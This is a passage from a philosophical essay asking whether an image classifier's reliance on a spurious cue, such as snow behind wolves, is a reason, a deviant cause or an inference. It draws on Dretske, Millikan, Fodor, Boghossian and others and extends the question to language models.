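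Defenders of the stance could reply that it misses nothing important, since on a reliability account neither the relay network nor the parallel one is deviant. They can say something similar about idle reasons. A network with a shape state that never affects the label behaves just like the pure snow detector, and from the intentional stance we would credit neither with a belief about shape. That may well be correct, but anyone who rejects reliability accounts will want to distinguish the relay network from the parallel one.

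Zerilli allows that the intentional stance is sometimes not enough, because we need design-level explanations to prevent and repair malfunctions. But the relay network is not malfunctioning in any obvious way. It computes exactly what its weights determine, and it would be strange to call only one of two networks broken when they always give the same answer.

A better proposal is to use the intentional stance to work out what the network believes, and the design stance to trace how those beliefs lead to the label. But Dennett's beliefs are patterns in what the whole system does. Zerilli writes that the beliefs we ascribe from the intentional stance "do not purport to exist as such somewhere deeper below the surface". If the belief that the animal looks like a wolf is not a particular state of the network, it has no path to the label that we could trace. To find a deviant route, we would need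 beliefs as Fodor understood them, as states inside the system. We would then have to say what makes one of these states about the animal and another about the snow. We can't settle that by successfully predicting the labels, because the predictions are the same for both networks.

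## Does the state that carries the cue represent anything?

We can trace a path from a belief to a label only if beliefs are states inside the network. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (*Philosophy of AI*, 2026), call this view representationalism and name Fodor and the philosopher Fred Dretske as advocates. On this view, a system believes something only if one of its internal states represents what is believed and plays the right causal role. So the snow can be the wolf classifier's reason only if the snow state is about something, such as the snow or the wolf, and produces the label because of what it is about.

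The second requirement is easy to miss, because a state could be about snow and cause the label even if being about snow made no difference. *It Is What You Think* quotes Dretske's version of this worry about people. If a brick breaks a window, the fact that it came from Hoboken doesn't help explain why the glass broke, and the fact that our beliefs are beliefs might be just as irrelevant to what we do. The same worry applies to a network, because it multiplies and adds activations, and the sum is the same whether or not they are about anything.

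### How training could give the snow state a meaning

Dretske's answer, in *Explaining Behavior* (1988), starts from a distinction between two kinds of cause. A triggering cause is an event that regularly brings about an effect, and a structuring cause is whatever makes the trigger have that effect. In *Psychological vs. Biological Explanations of Behavior* (2004), Dretske gives the example of a computer mouse. Moving the mouse triggers the cursor's movement, while the computer's hardware and programming are the structuring causes. Ludwig's *Dretske on Explaining Behavior* (1993) uses a thermostat. A drop in temperature triggers the heater, but the way somebody wired the thermostat explains why the drop turns on the heater and not the washing machine.

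Dretske thinks that asking for someone's reasons is asking for a structuring cause. Nerve signals trigger the movement of an arm, and the person's beliefs and desires explain why signals of that kind move the arm in that way. The two explanations don't compete, because they answer different questions.

On Dretske's account, an inner state starts out as an indicator. In his strict sense, a state indicates snow if, given fixed background conditions, the probability of snow when the state occurs is one. An indicator can't be wrong, since a state that occurs without snow doesn't indicate snow. To explain how beliefs can be wrong, Dretske adds a history of learning. If learning connects the state to an output because the state indicates snow, the state acquires the function of indicating snow. It can then misrepresent by failing at that function.

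Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, illustrates Dretske's view with a bird that learns to eat red pellets. The bird's visual system already enters a certain state when red pellets are in view. The pellets taste good, so a connection forms between that state and pecking, partly because the state correlates with red pellets. For Dretske, the bird now thinks that red pellets are in front of it, and this thought causes the pecking in virtue of its content.

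Butlin argues that AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012, meets the same conditions. Some pattern of activations tends to occur when it is shown pictures of pandas. Training adjusts the weights after each picture to make the correct label more probable, so it tends to preserve weights that lead from this pattern to "panda". The wolf classifier fits the account even better. Inception already had a pattern of activations that varied with snow before the researchers chose their photographs, just as the bird already responded to red. The regression then connected this pattern to "wolf" because snow and wolves appeared together in the twenty photographs. If Dretske is right, the pattern is a primitive sort of belief, and the snow is the classifier's reason for answering "wolf".

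If a programmer typed the same weights into another computer, the copy would give the same labels, but no learning would have connected its snow state to "wolf", so on Dretske's account it would have no belief about snow. Butlin reports Dennett's objection that it is unclear why learning has to make the connection, when evolution or design could make it just as well. Dretske needs the learning requirement to exclude thermostats and the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. Ludwig finds the appeal to history implausible because, if we became convinced that someone had existed for only five minutes, we would still explain his actions by his reasons.

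Ludwig's deeper objection is that the snow state acquires the function of indicating snow only when training connects it to "wolf", so that function can't explain the connection. The connection formed because the state correlated with snow in the photographs, which was already true before the state represented anything. One could reply that mentioning the content is a way of referring to this past correlation. Ludwig asks why we shouldn't then just cite the correlation, and for the classifier it is hard to see why not. The regression gave the state a large weight because the state separated the two labels, and adding that it means "snow" explains nothing further about the weight.

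*Can mental representations be triggering causes?* (2003) describes a related and widespread complaint that Dretske explains why a type of state causes a type of movement, when we wanted to know how content matters on each occasion. This matters for deviance because an accident like the blink in Yashin's example happens on one occasion, and an account of training leaves it out.

Ludwig also points out that what a belief causes depends on other beliefs and desires. If I believe that you have insulted me, I may insult you back, plot against you or do nothing, so no single output can be what the belief was for. This objection doesn't apply to the wolf classifier, because its snow state always makes the same label more likely. But that is only because the classifier lacks the other attitudes that make a belief's effects vary, and Hurley's holism requires those attitudes.

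### A classifier learns but does not act

Butlin accepts the learning requirement but doubts that Dretske's conditions are enough for agency, since AlexNet meets them and doesn't seem to pursue any goal. It has the function of classifying pictures, but a heart also has a function and isn't an agent. Butlin bases the further condition for agency on the difference between two kinds of training.

In supervised learning, which produced AlexNet and the wolf classifier, the feedback specifies the correct output for each input, and the output has no effect on which input comes next. In reinforcement learning, a system receives a numerical reward, and its outputs affect the situations it meets later. It may have to give up a reward now to reach a larger one. In Q-learning, a common method, the system keeps an estimate Q of the total reward that will follow each action in each situation, and adjusts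 it in the direction of

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

where R is the immediate reward, Q(s, a) is the estimate for the action it has just taken, Q(s′, a′) is the estimate for the best action in the new situation, and γ is a discount on later rewards. Suppose that opening a door earns nothing but leads to a room where the best action has an estimated value of 10. With a discount of 0.9 and a starting estimate of zero for the door, the result is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9, so the estimate for opening the door goes up. The system comes to open the door because of what it leads to.

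Butlin concludes that a system is an agent only if the learning that shapes its outputs is sensitive to their usefulness over a whole episode of interaction. AlexNet and the wolf classifier fail this test. Hans plausibly passes, since his stopping led to a carrot and he moved around to keep the questioner in view. A game-playing program could also pass while relying on a cue, such as a screen colour that happened to go with high scores during training. The colour might then be its reason for a move.

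If Butlin is right, the label "wolf" isn't an action, and the snow can't be a reason for action. But his argument leaves open whether the state that carries the snow cue represents anything, and so whether the snow could be a reason for a belief, which doesn't require a goal.

### Snow, wolf or neither?

If the snow state represents something, it could represent snow, pale areas at the bottom of the picture, wolves or the label "wolf", because it occurred with all of these in the training photographs.

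Dretske faced the same difficulty with bacteria that steer by internal magnets. The magnets point them towards the oxygen-free water they need. If a magnet's function is to indicate the direction of such water, then a scientist who holds a bar magnet nearby makes it misrepresent. But if its function is only to indicate the direction of the magnetic field, it still represents correctly. Feser (2010) reports that Dretske regarded this indeterminacy as a serious problem. A photograph of a husky on snow raises the same problem for the classifier, whose state misrepresents if its function is to indicate wolves but not if its function is to indicate snow.

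Dretske's strict notion of indication doesn't remove the indeterminacy. Every snowy picture among the twenty showed a wolf. If the researchers' choice of pictures counts as one of the fixed background conditions, the state indicated wolves as well as snow, and it could have acquired the function of indicating either. Otherwise, it never indicated wolves. The theory doesn't specify which conditions to hold fixed. It does give a clear answer for the usual Waterbirds training set, where some of the birds on water were landbirds, so a state that responded to water never indicated a waterbird.

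Other philosophers rely more on function. Goldstein and Levinstein describe Karen Neander's view that a perceptual state is about whatever it has the function of responding to. Toads have a state that fires at small, dark, moving things. Natural selection favoured it because it helped toads catch flies, but on Neander's view it is about small, dark, moving things, not flies. By the same reasoning, the snow state is about snow, even though training connected it to the label because snow appeared with wolves.

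Ruth Millikan looks instead at how a signal is used. *Teleosemantics* illustrates her distinction between a signal's producer and its consumer with monkeys' alarm calls. Monkeys that hear a leopard alarm run into trees, and monkeys that hear an eagle alarm look up. A call is true when the hearers' response would help them survive, so the first call means that there is a leopard. In the classifier, the consumer would be the step that turns the snow state into a label. Training kept that step because "wolf" was the right answer when the snow state occurred, so the state would mean that there is a wolf, and a husky on snow would be a false alarm. But training checked only whether the output matched the label on file. If someone had mislabelled a husky "wolf", the output "wolf" would still have counted as a success. On Millikan's approach, then, the state may mean only that the picture has the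 label "wolf".

Nicholas Shea (2018) has a related account of function, which Butlin summarises. When natural selection or learning from feedback preserves a feature because of its effects, the feature's function is to produce those effects. Training preserved the connection from snow to "wolf" because it produced correct labels, so its function is to produce correct labels. This helps with a question that the intentional stance did not settle, whether the snow detector mistakes huskies on snow for wolves or uses "wolf" as its signal for snow. If its training rewarded labels that matched the animal, then that history makes it a mistake to label a husky "wolf". But we could still say either that the snow state is about wolves, or that it is about snow and only the output is about wolves.

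Fodor bases representation on a relation between causes instead of on function. Zebras make us think of zebras, and so do cleverly painted mules. As Goldstein and Levinstein explain, the thought is still about zebras on his account, because painted mules cause it only because zebras do, and not the other way round. Wolves set off the snow state only because they are standing on snow. If snow stopped setting it off, wolves would stop too, but snow would still set it off if there were no wolves. So on Fodor's account, the state is about snow.

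*Covariance II* questions this kind of test using the example of mice and shrews. Shrews make people think "mouse" because they look like mice. If shrews no longer had this effect, this might be because they looked different, in which case mice would still make people think "mouse". But it might also be because mouse-like looks no longer had the effect, in which case mice wouldn't have it either. The same doubt arises about snow, which sets off the classifier's state because it is pale. If pale areas no longer set it off, snow wouldn't either, and the state may really be about pale areas.

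The Waterbirds networks are even harder for Fodor to explain. Either a waterbird or water can raise their "waterbird" score without the other. Since neither connection depends on the other, the score seems to represent "waterbird or water", in which case a high score for a landbird on water isn't a mistake. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem.

| Account | What the snow state is about | A husky on snow that gets the label "wolf" |
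|---|---|---|
| Dretske, if the choice of photographs is not a background condition | Snow, or a pale area | True belief about the background, bad generalisation |
| Dretske, if the choice is a background condition | Possibly a wolf | Possibly a false belief about a wolf |
| Neander | Snow | True belief about the background, bad generalisation |
| Millikan, and Shea if content follows function | A wolf, or a picture labelled "wolf" | False belief about the animal or its label |
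| Fodor | Snow, or a pale area | True belief about the background, bad generalisation |
| Dretske, if a programmer typed in the weights | Nothing | No belief |

The kind of error the classifier makes depends on what, if anything, the state represents. If the state is about snow, the classifier is right about the snow and goes wrong in moving from snow to "wolf", so the snow could be a bad reason. If the state is about wolves, the classifier makes no such move but misperceives the animal. The snow misleads it as paint misleads someone who takes a mule for a zebra. She doesn't reason from the paint, because she doesn't know it is there. The snow would then not be a reason at all, even though the classifier would have a belief. If the state is about nothing, the snow merely causes the label.

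None of the theories has won wide acceptance, which makes it harder to choose between them. Godfrey-Smith (1992), in *Indication and adaptation*, argues that Dretske's attempt to combine correlation with function fails to produce representation. Slater, in *Naturalizing Semantics*, argues that neither Dretske's proposal nor Fodor's does what its author hoped. The blog post *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?* reports that some philosophers think nobody ever properly solved the disjunction problem, though its author thinks the theories made real progress.

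Mendelovici (2012), in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, argues that theories like Dretske's, Fodor's and Millikan's have trouble allowing for errors that occur in the same way every time, because they take a state to be about whatever it regularly goes with. Our experiences of colour might be wrong in this way, if it turns out that objects have no colours. A shortcut that mistakes every snowy picture for a wolf makes a similar error. On these theories, the error tends to count as an accurate report of snow, unless the shortcut happened to give correct answers on the training data.

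### Could the deviance lie in the training?

If Dretske is right that reasons are structuring causes, we should look for deviance in the training as well as in the path from picture to label. The training photographs contained good evidence about what wolves look like. That evidence favoured labelling the wolves in the photographs "wolf", and it led the classifier to do so, but only because they all happened to be on snow. Similarly, the climber's reasons brought about what they favoured, but by the wrong route.

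But inferring the snow rule from those photographs alone was not unreasonable. A child whose only picture book shows every wolf on snow may also conclude that animals on snow are wolves, and she would not have reasoned badly from her evidence.

It is also doubtful that the classifier ever had the evidence. Butlin discusses a system trained by supervised learning to copy a reinforcement learner's moves. The copy behaves in the same way, but the usefulness of its moves explains them only because that usefulness helped produce the training data. Similarly, the fact that the animals were wolves explains the classifier's labels only because it was the researchers' reason for labelling the pictures as they did.

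Suppose a network recognises animals by shape, labels a thousand new photographs of wolves and huskies, and trains on its own labels. All the wolves happen to be on snow and all the huskies elsewhere, so the network comes to rely on snow. Its shape-based judgements caused the snow rule, but they also support it, because they are a thousand correct observations that fit the rule. If the network has reasons, it has generalised from them in the ordinary way, and the only problem was an unrepresentative sample.

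Dretske's account leaves little room for a deviant shortcut. The snow state has content only if training connected it to the label because of what it indicated, and the shortcut is then a normal case of acting on content. If the connection arose by chance, for instance from the random weights with which a network usually starts, the state has no function and so no content, and there is no reason that could cause the output in a deviant way.

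### Standing in for a concept

Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, suggests that a network can succeed with something less than a concept. He uses an undemanding notion of a concept. A dog that treats a second dog sometimes as a hunting partner and sometimes as a threat, and a third always as a threat, seems to combine its representations of individuals with its representations of what they can be. Concepts in this sense can be recombined, used in the absence of the things they are about, and connected to other concepts in new ways. Boge doubts that current networks have them, partly because networks are usually trained on a single objective, which he thinks gives them too little of this flexibility.

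He credits networks with functional concept proxies instead. A proxy plays the same causal roles as a concept in some set of tasks, but not in some task outside it. In Clever Hans cases, the proxy fails beyond the training and test data. For example, the snow state is a proxy for the concept of a wolf on pictures like the twenty photographs, but not on pictures of wolves on grass.

Boge's notion of a proxy explains how a model can give the right label without any belief about wolves, but it can't establish that the snow is a reason. He allows that an automatic door with an electric eye presumably has a proxy for "person", though only because its designers put it there. The snow state also fits his standards for a concept poorly. Inception's early layers helped it recognise many kinds of thing, so a pattern that varies with snow could have contributed to other labels, but in the wolf classifier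 it can contribute only to a choice between two labels.

Boge is more interested in the opposite problem, which he calls the Actually Smart Hans Problem. A network might succeed because it has found features that generalise well but that people have no concept for. An output that looks like a lucky guess from an odd correlation might then rest on a better reason than any we have. He discusses AlphaFold2, which in a 2020 competition predicted about two-thirds of the protein structures to within experimental accuracy. If we can't identify the feature a network relies on, we can't tell whether it is relevant to the task, or therefore whether the network has taken a shortcut.

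### Reasons for single neurons

Hornischer and Leitgeb (2025), in *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons*, offer a mathematical definition that we can apply to a cue directly. They choose a finite set of "possible worlds", such as pictures with their labels, and treat a proposition as the set of worlds in which it is true. A neuron's reasons vector is the list of its activations in those worlds. To see what the neuron speaks for, they start with a probability for each world, multiply it by e raised to the neuron's activation there, and rescale the results to add up to one. The strength with which the neuron speaks for a proposition A is

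½ log (odds of A after the update ÷ odds of A before it)

A positive strength counts in favour of A and a negative one against it.

We can try this on the invented snow detector. The four kinds of picture are four worlds, and each world's starting probability is its share of the set. A neuron has activation 1 when there is snow and 0 when there isn't. The usual set is 45% wolves on snow, 5% wolves on grass, 5% huskies on snow and 45% huskies on grass. The odds of a wolf start at 1 and become (0.45e + 0.05) ÷ (0.05e + 0.45), or about 2.17, after the update. Half the natural logarithm of 2.17 is 0.39.

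| Set of pictures | Strength for "there is snow" | Strength for "there is a wolf" |
|---|---|---|
| Every wolf on snow, every husky on grass | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Usual set | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| Balanced set | 0.50 | 0 |

The cue meets the definition on the usual set but not on the balanced one. When every wolf is on snow and every snowy scene has a wolf, "there is snow" and "there is a wolf" are true in the same worlds. They therefore count as one proposition, and the method can't determine which of them the neuron is a reason for. This is the problem of content again, and here the answer depends on which worlds are chosen.

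The definition also gives a reasons vector to every neuron, whether or not it affects the output, so Hornischer and Leitgeb test their interpretations by changing activations. In LeNet, a small network that reads handwritten digits, reversing the twenty neurons that counted most strongly against the correct digit changed the answer every time for nine of the ten digits. Steering the network towards a chosen digit worked about 60% of the time for most digits. These tests show that the neurons affect the output. But the researchers chose the probabilities that a neuron updates, usually making them equal for all worlds. Nobody has found those probabilities in the network as beliefs. A snow neuron could therefore be good evidence for "wolf" relative to them, and cause the label, without the network treating it as evidence.

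Hornischer and Leitgeb also train networks to have stronger reasons, and ask whether a model can then perform well "for the right reasons". They add a term to the training objective that rewards each output neuron for being a strong reason for its own label. With this term, LeNet kept 78.6% accuracy at one level of noise designed to mislead it, against 69.9% for the ordinary version, and 44.6% against 27.1% at a higher level. But the term measures strength on the training examples. If every wolf among them is on snow, an output neuron that responds only to snow scores as well as one that responds to the animal. The term could discourage this shortcut only if the training examples included exceptions, such as wolves on grass.

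### Representation and belief in language models

Goldstein and Levinstein ask the same questions about language models, which predict the next word of a text. They take five conditions from different theories of representation. A state should carry information about the world, affect what the system does, take part in something like ordinary reasoning, mirror the structure of what it represents, and result from a process of selection. The snow state does well on information, causal effect and selection. It does poorly on the other two, because a single number that rises with snow mirrors almost none of snow's structure, and the classifier uses it for no other inference.

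The case for representation is stronger in language models. Researchers trained one, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it a board or the rules. They could work out from its activations whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. When they edited those activations, its predicted moves changed accordingly. It also did just as well on games that began with an opening move they had left out of training. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that such models represent the board, though they note evidence that Othello-GPT chooses its moves partly through thousands of narrow rules.

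They also consider the objection that language models only memorise text and use shallow heuristics. They say that whether this threatens representation depends on the theory of representation. If representing something is just carrying information about it, a model can take shortcuts and still represent. If representation requires robust models of the world and recognisable reasoning, shortcuts may rule it out. They reply that models often generalise well beyond their training data. This is good evidence about the abilities that generalise, but it doesn't answer the objection for outputs that do come from shortcuts.

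A failure to generalise doesn't prove that a model lacks a belief or an ability, either. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) point out that people asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark readily answer, without noticing that it was Noah. We don't conclude that they know nothing about the story, because something else may have kept them from using what they know. Similarly, the Waterbirds networks misclassified birds on unusual backgrounds but recognised them on grey ones. If these networks have beliefs about birds, their use of a shortcut doesn't prove that those beliefs are missing.

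Goldstein and Levinstein think there is strong evidence that language models have representations, but that it is still an open question whether they have beliefs, desires and intentions. A belief has to guide behaviour together with desires, and it is unclear whether a model's behaviour is stable enough for that when small changes to a prompt can change the output. Models that write and test software over many steps seem to have plans, but users set their goals, and their tendencies may be a patchwork from different stages of training. Butlin thinks agency also depends on how a model learned. On his criterion, a model trained only to predict the next word isn't an agent, because its outputs never affected its inputs during training, but reinforcement learning over whole episodes could make it one.

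Goldstein and Levinstein expect representationalists to make faster progress than people who judge by behaviour, because researchers can examine everything inside a language model. But finding a state that represents the cue wouldn't show that the cue is a reason, because the state could still be a mental cause that doesn't count in favour of the output.

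## Is the step from cue to output an inference?

Suppose the wolf classifier's snow state is about snow. It could still lead to the label "wolf" only by association, the way hearing "salt" makes people think of pepper. Someone who thinks of pepper in this way has not concluded anything, and it would be odd to ask for her grounds. Likewise, the classifier would not have reasoned from its snow state, even though that state has content and causes the label. So we need to know how inference differs from association.

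### Taking one thing to support another

In *What is inference?*, Boghossian (2012) describes waking up and remembering that it rained last night. He knows that if it rained, the streets are wet, so he concludes that the streets are wet. This is an inference only if the earlier beliefs did more than cause the last one. He illustrates this with an example from Alvin Plantinga, in which a man's belief that he sees Aline makes him drop his coffee, which stains his shirt, and he comes to believe that his shirt is stained. The belief about Aline helped cause the belief about the shirt, but the man did not infer one from the other.

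Boghossian thinks that even a direct causal link, unlike this roundabout chain, can fall short of inference. In a habitual depressive, the thought "I am having so much fun" may directly and regularly cause the thought that there is so much suffering in the world. This isn't an inference, because the depressive does not take the first thought to support the second. Boghossian's taking condition therefore requires that someone who infers takes the premises to support the conclusion, and draws the conclusion because of that.

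The condition allows for bad reasoning, since people can be wrong about what supports what. If someone believes that only wolves go out in snow and concludes from the snow in a photograph that the animal is a wolf, they have made an inference. The condition also explains why nobody could infer Fermat's Last Theorem directly from the basic axioms of arithmetic. The axioms entail the theorem, but without the long proof an ordinary person can't see them as supporting it.

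The wolf classifier doesn't meet the condition. It has a state that varies with snow and a weight that links this state to "wolf", but no state that represents snow as evidence of a wolf. The weight makes snow count towards the label, but this isn't enough for it to be the taking. If a strong link were enough for inference, the depressive would be inferring too, since his two thoughts are also strongly linked.

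Boghossian limits his account to reasoning that a person does consciously and voluntarily, even if it is quick and easy. He calls this "System 1.5 and up", after a distinction psychologists often draw between System 1, which is fast and automatic, and System 2, which is slow and takes effort. The account leaves out subpersonal processes, such as those by which the visual system works out how far away something is, because they go on inside a person without being things she does. He allows that System 1 reasoning may be an automatic process with no taking in it. His account therefore implies only that the classifier doesn't do what he does on waking. It might still do something like what happens in us when an answer comes to mind.

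### The regress

It is hard to say what taking is. If it is a belief that one's premises support one's conclusion, then requiring it for inference seems to ask too much of children. In one of Boghossian's examples, Luke is playing hide-and-seek and sees Drew's bicycle leaning against a tree. He thinks that Drew would not have left the bicycle there if he were hiding behind that tree, and concludes that Drew must be behind the hedge. Luke seems to be reasoning, but he may not have the concept of a premise or of support.

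There is also a danger of infinite regress, which Lewis Carroll pointed out in 1895. If the belief that the premises support the conclusion is another premise, the thinker needs a further belief that the enlarged set of premises supports the conclusion, and so on without end. Boghossian finds a similar problem in the idea that to infer is to follow a rule. To follow the rule "answer any email that calls for an answer immediately", he has to notice that an email calls for an answer and conclude that he should answer it now. Following the rule therefore takes an inference, so if every inference also consists in following a rule, nobody could ever begin to infer.

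The regress stops if a rule can work through an automatic process that the thinker never consults. But Boghossian thinks that the thinker then no longer takes the premises to support the conclusion, and some thoughts merely cause others. He eventually suggests accepting rule-following as a basic capacity that we can't analyse. This doesn't help much with a neural network, because it doesn't tell us what to look for inside one. He rejects automatic processes as an account of conscious reasoning, but a classifier has no other kind of process.

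Smithies argues in *Inference Without the Taking Condition* that we should give up the condition. A toddler who hears the front door open and says "Dada!" knows that her father is home. A dog that fetches a ball when it hears the door knows something similar. It is hard to see how they could know this except by inference, and neither has a concept of support. Adults also infer without taking their premises to support their conclusions. You might go to bed wondering whether a friend will cancel a bike ride because of the weather forecast, and wake up knowing that she will.

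Smithies adds that we often do things for reasons without representing them as reasons. A child can choose chocolate ice cream because she likes it, without thinking about whether liking it is a reason to choose it. If choices can rest on reasons in this way, it is unclear why conclusions can't. Boghossian's main reply is that we hold people responsible for their inferences, so an inference must be something they do. But toddlers act for reasons even though we don't hold them responsible for what they do.

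The most relevant of Smithies's arguments here is that taking doesn't even separate inference from association. Suppose the depressive does take his having fun to support the conclusion that the world is full of suffering. This taking might trigger, by association, the belief that he is the King of Spain, and that would clearly not be an inference. It might trigger the belief that the world is full of suffering in the same way. He would then believe the conclusion because he takes the premise to support it, but he would not have inferred it. Boghossian admits in a note that the taking has to cause the conclusion "in the right way", so the problem of deviant causal chains remains.

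Smithies also borrows an example of a deviant step from John Turri. Because of a malfunction in his brain, Wilt's belief that the lettuce has wilted directly causes him to believe that the Patriots will win twelve games this season, with no other mental state in between. So a single faulty connection would be enough for deviance in a network. The good reason doesn't have to act through some other state, as it does when the shape state sets off the snow state.

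Smithies doubts that we can define the right kind of causation, and suggests that we may have to treat inference as a basic notion. A classifier could satisfy his account more easily than Boghossian's, because his does not require a state that represents support. But he still requires that the premise and the conclusion be representations that belong to the thinker, and it is not obvious that anything in a classifier meets this condition.

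### Demons, spots and faces

Valaris, in *What Reasoning Might Be*, keeps the taking condition and names it after the logician Gottlob Frege, whose description of inference inspired it. His example of what it excludes is reading faces. We are fairly good at judging people's emotions from small facial movements that we couldn't list. Valaris doesn't count these judgements as inferences, although some psychologists call them unconscious inferences. If we misread a face, he says, the mistake is more like a perceptual illusion than bad reasoning, and nobody would call us hasty or irresponsible.

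On this view, a classifier that labels a husky on snow "wolf" has made the same kind of mistake as someone who misreads a face. A person who guessed "wolf" after a glance at the snow could be hasty, because they could have looked more carefully, but the classifier has no more careful method available.

Another of Valaris's examples is closer to a shortcut that works. Tom believes that certain spots on a person's face are the mark of a demon, and that anyone with the mark will soon die, so when he sees the spots on Bob, he concludes that Bob will soon die. The spots are actually a sign of advanced disease, so they support the conclusion. Valaris thinks Tom's conclusion is still unjustified, because Tom has no good grounds for taking the spots as evidence. Valaris infers that a taking must be a state that can be justified or unjustified, as a belief can. A mere impression that the spots are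 evidence would not be enough, since Tom's impression is accurate and his conclusion is still unjustified.

Tom and the wolf classifier both rely on a sign without understanding why it goes with the answer. But Tom has a mistaken view about the connection, which we could criticise even if such spots never misled him. The classifier has no view about why snow goes with wolves, so we can criticise its snow rule only for being unreliable on other pictures.

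### Inference without awareness

In *Inferential Transitions*, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think that philosophers have focused too much on conscious reasoning. Suppose you are so absorbed in a book that you don't consciously notice your front door opening. Your landlord is usually the one who opens it, but you know he is abroad, and a moment later you find yourself believing that your roommate is home. If you had merely associated the door with whoever usually opens it, you would have thought of the landlord.

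They also cite an experiment in which people read a sentence of the form "if p then q" for two and a half seconds, and then saw "p" for a twentieth of a second, too briefly to notice it. This made "q" easier to process, but showing "q" in the same way did not make "p" easier. An association should have helped in both directions, whereas the logical rule runs only from "p" to "q".

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum define a "bare inferential transition" as a move between two discursive representations that follows a rule built into the system. A discursive representation has distinct parts in a definite arrangement, like the words in a sentence. "Bananas are often yellow" has the parts "bananas", "are" and "often yellow", whereas you can cut a picture of a banana anywhere and each piece will still show part of the scene. The rule must apply because of how the parts are arranged, whatever the representations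 are about, as in the step from "p" and "if p then q" to "q". The rule is built in if the system makes the step whenever representations of the right form occur and nothing interferes. Since the system doesn't have to represent the rule, Carroll's regress doesn't arise.

They also give a test for telling inference from association. If you learn that bananas are really red and that the yellow ones you have seen were part of an elaborate prank, you will stop inferring that something is yellow from its being a banana. Philosophers call this kind of information a defeater, because it removes the support that a consideration gives to a conclusion. Associations don't respond to defeaters. If a strange experiment has linked the thought of the American president to the thought that the sun will one day explode, learning that the two are unrelated won't break the link. You would have to keep encountering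 one without the other.

By this test, the link between snow and "wolf" looks like an association. We can't tell the wolf classifier that huskies go out in snow, because it accepts only pictures. We could weaken the link by refitting the weights on photographs of snow without wolves and wolves without snow, which is roughly how Kirichenko and colleagues reduced their networks' reliance on backgrounds. But an association should ideally also run in both directions, as between salt and pepper, and nothing in the classifier leads from "wolf" back to the snow state.

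Another of Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's examples fits better. They imagine a system with a built-in routine that always moves from "it is raining" to "the streets are wet". It follows a rule, but they deny that it infers, because the rule is about rain and streets and not about the form of the representations. The weight from the snow state to "wolf" works the same way. To infer, the classifier would need one state with the content that there is snow, another with the content that if there is snow there is a wolf, and a general way of combining any two states of that form. Instead, the weight takes the place of both the second premise and the rule, and it can't combine with anything else.

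The classifier therefore fails to infer because its states lack a sentence-like structure, not because it is unconscious. This argument depends on the claim that human thoughts have such a structure, which Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum acknowledge is disputed. If human thoughts turned out to be more like activations, the classifier's lack of structure wouldn't show that it fails to infer.

They also describe an error in which someone believes "if p then q" and "not q", which should lead her to "not p". But she associates "not q" with "p", and so she thinks "p". They don't count this as a faulty inference, because the association produced the thought and the inference rule played no part. A more capable model, one that could infer, might take a shortcut in the same way, by responding to a cue before its reasoning had any effect. Its answer would then be a failure to reason rather than bad reasoning.

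Cameron Buckner sets a lower threshold for inference in *Rational Inference: The Lowest Bounds* (2019), which argues that animals without language can make rational inferences. In his view, a practical inference is fundamentally a judgement about categories, in which an animal finds a situation similar to others it has met and acts accordingly. Its choice can be rational if it depends on how the animal represents the situation and if the features it compares suit its environment. Buckner also cites evidence that animals are sensitive to these judgements of similarity in ways that give them some control over their behaviour.

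This account suits the wolf classifier better than the other accounts do, because the classifier only sorts pictures by similarity. But the feature it matches distinguishes wolves from huskies only in the twenty photographs, not in the places where they live. The classifier also has no control over its judgements. The regression returns a probability, which could indicate how good the match is, but the classifier does not withhold a judgement or re-examine the picture when the probability is close to one half. Hans, who moved to get a better view of the questioner, comes closer to what Buckner has in mind.

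### A person and her parts

Boghossian, Smithies and Valaris all distinguish what a thinker does from what goes on inside her. Smithies suggests that a representation may belong to the person, rather than to one of her subpersonal systems, only if she can bring its content to consciousness, though she doesn't have to do so while inferring. For example, if you wake up knowing that your friend will cancel the ride, you can recall, if asked, that she never cycles in the rain.

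Nothing in the wolf classifier corresponds to this difference. The snow state helps to produce one label, and the classifier has no wider point of view to which that state's content could be available or hidden. We might conclude that everything in the classifier is subpersonal. In that case it makes no inferences in Boghossian's sense, and its shortcut can't be bad reasoning, just as a visual system that produces an illusion hasn't reasoned badly. The shortcut can't be deviant in the strict sense either, because the classifier would have no reasons of its own that could produce the label in the wrong way.

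Even if the classifier has no subpersonal level, it doesn't follow that all of its states are its own. By that reasoning, a thermostat's reading would be one of the thermostat's premises. The distinction between personal and subpersonal levels was meant to separate thinking from the mere workings of a mechanism, so the fact that a system has only a mechanism is no reason to credit it with thinking.

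A better reply is to drop consciousness from the test and ask how widely the rest of the system can use a state. You can use your knowledge that your friend avoids the rain to plan a picnic, decide to lend her an umbrella or explain why she sold her bicycle. On this test, a network's states could belong to the whole network to different degrees. The snow state would do badly, since it affects only two labels. A language model would do better, because whatever it writes becomes input to its later steps. However, a shortcut could also run through activations that never appear in the text.

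### Do language models reason?

The dispute about whether AI systems reason is mostly about language models. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) describe a split between people who credit these models with human-like capacities and people who attribute their success to shallow pattern matching. They trace the dispute to deep disagreements about what language and cognition are.

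Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, argues that the usual definitions of reasoning don't fit transformers, the networks on which most language models are based. Most of the definitions he surveys describe reasoning as thinking logically and systematically to reach a conclusion. A transformer takes in a text up to some maximum length and assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of one. Højer describes this as a Markov kernel, a function from each text to a set of probabilities. Training brings these probabilities close to those in the data, but it doesn't guarantee that the model's output will be logical. He concludes that when a model seems to apply a logical rule, it has reproduced a regularity in the data.

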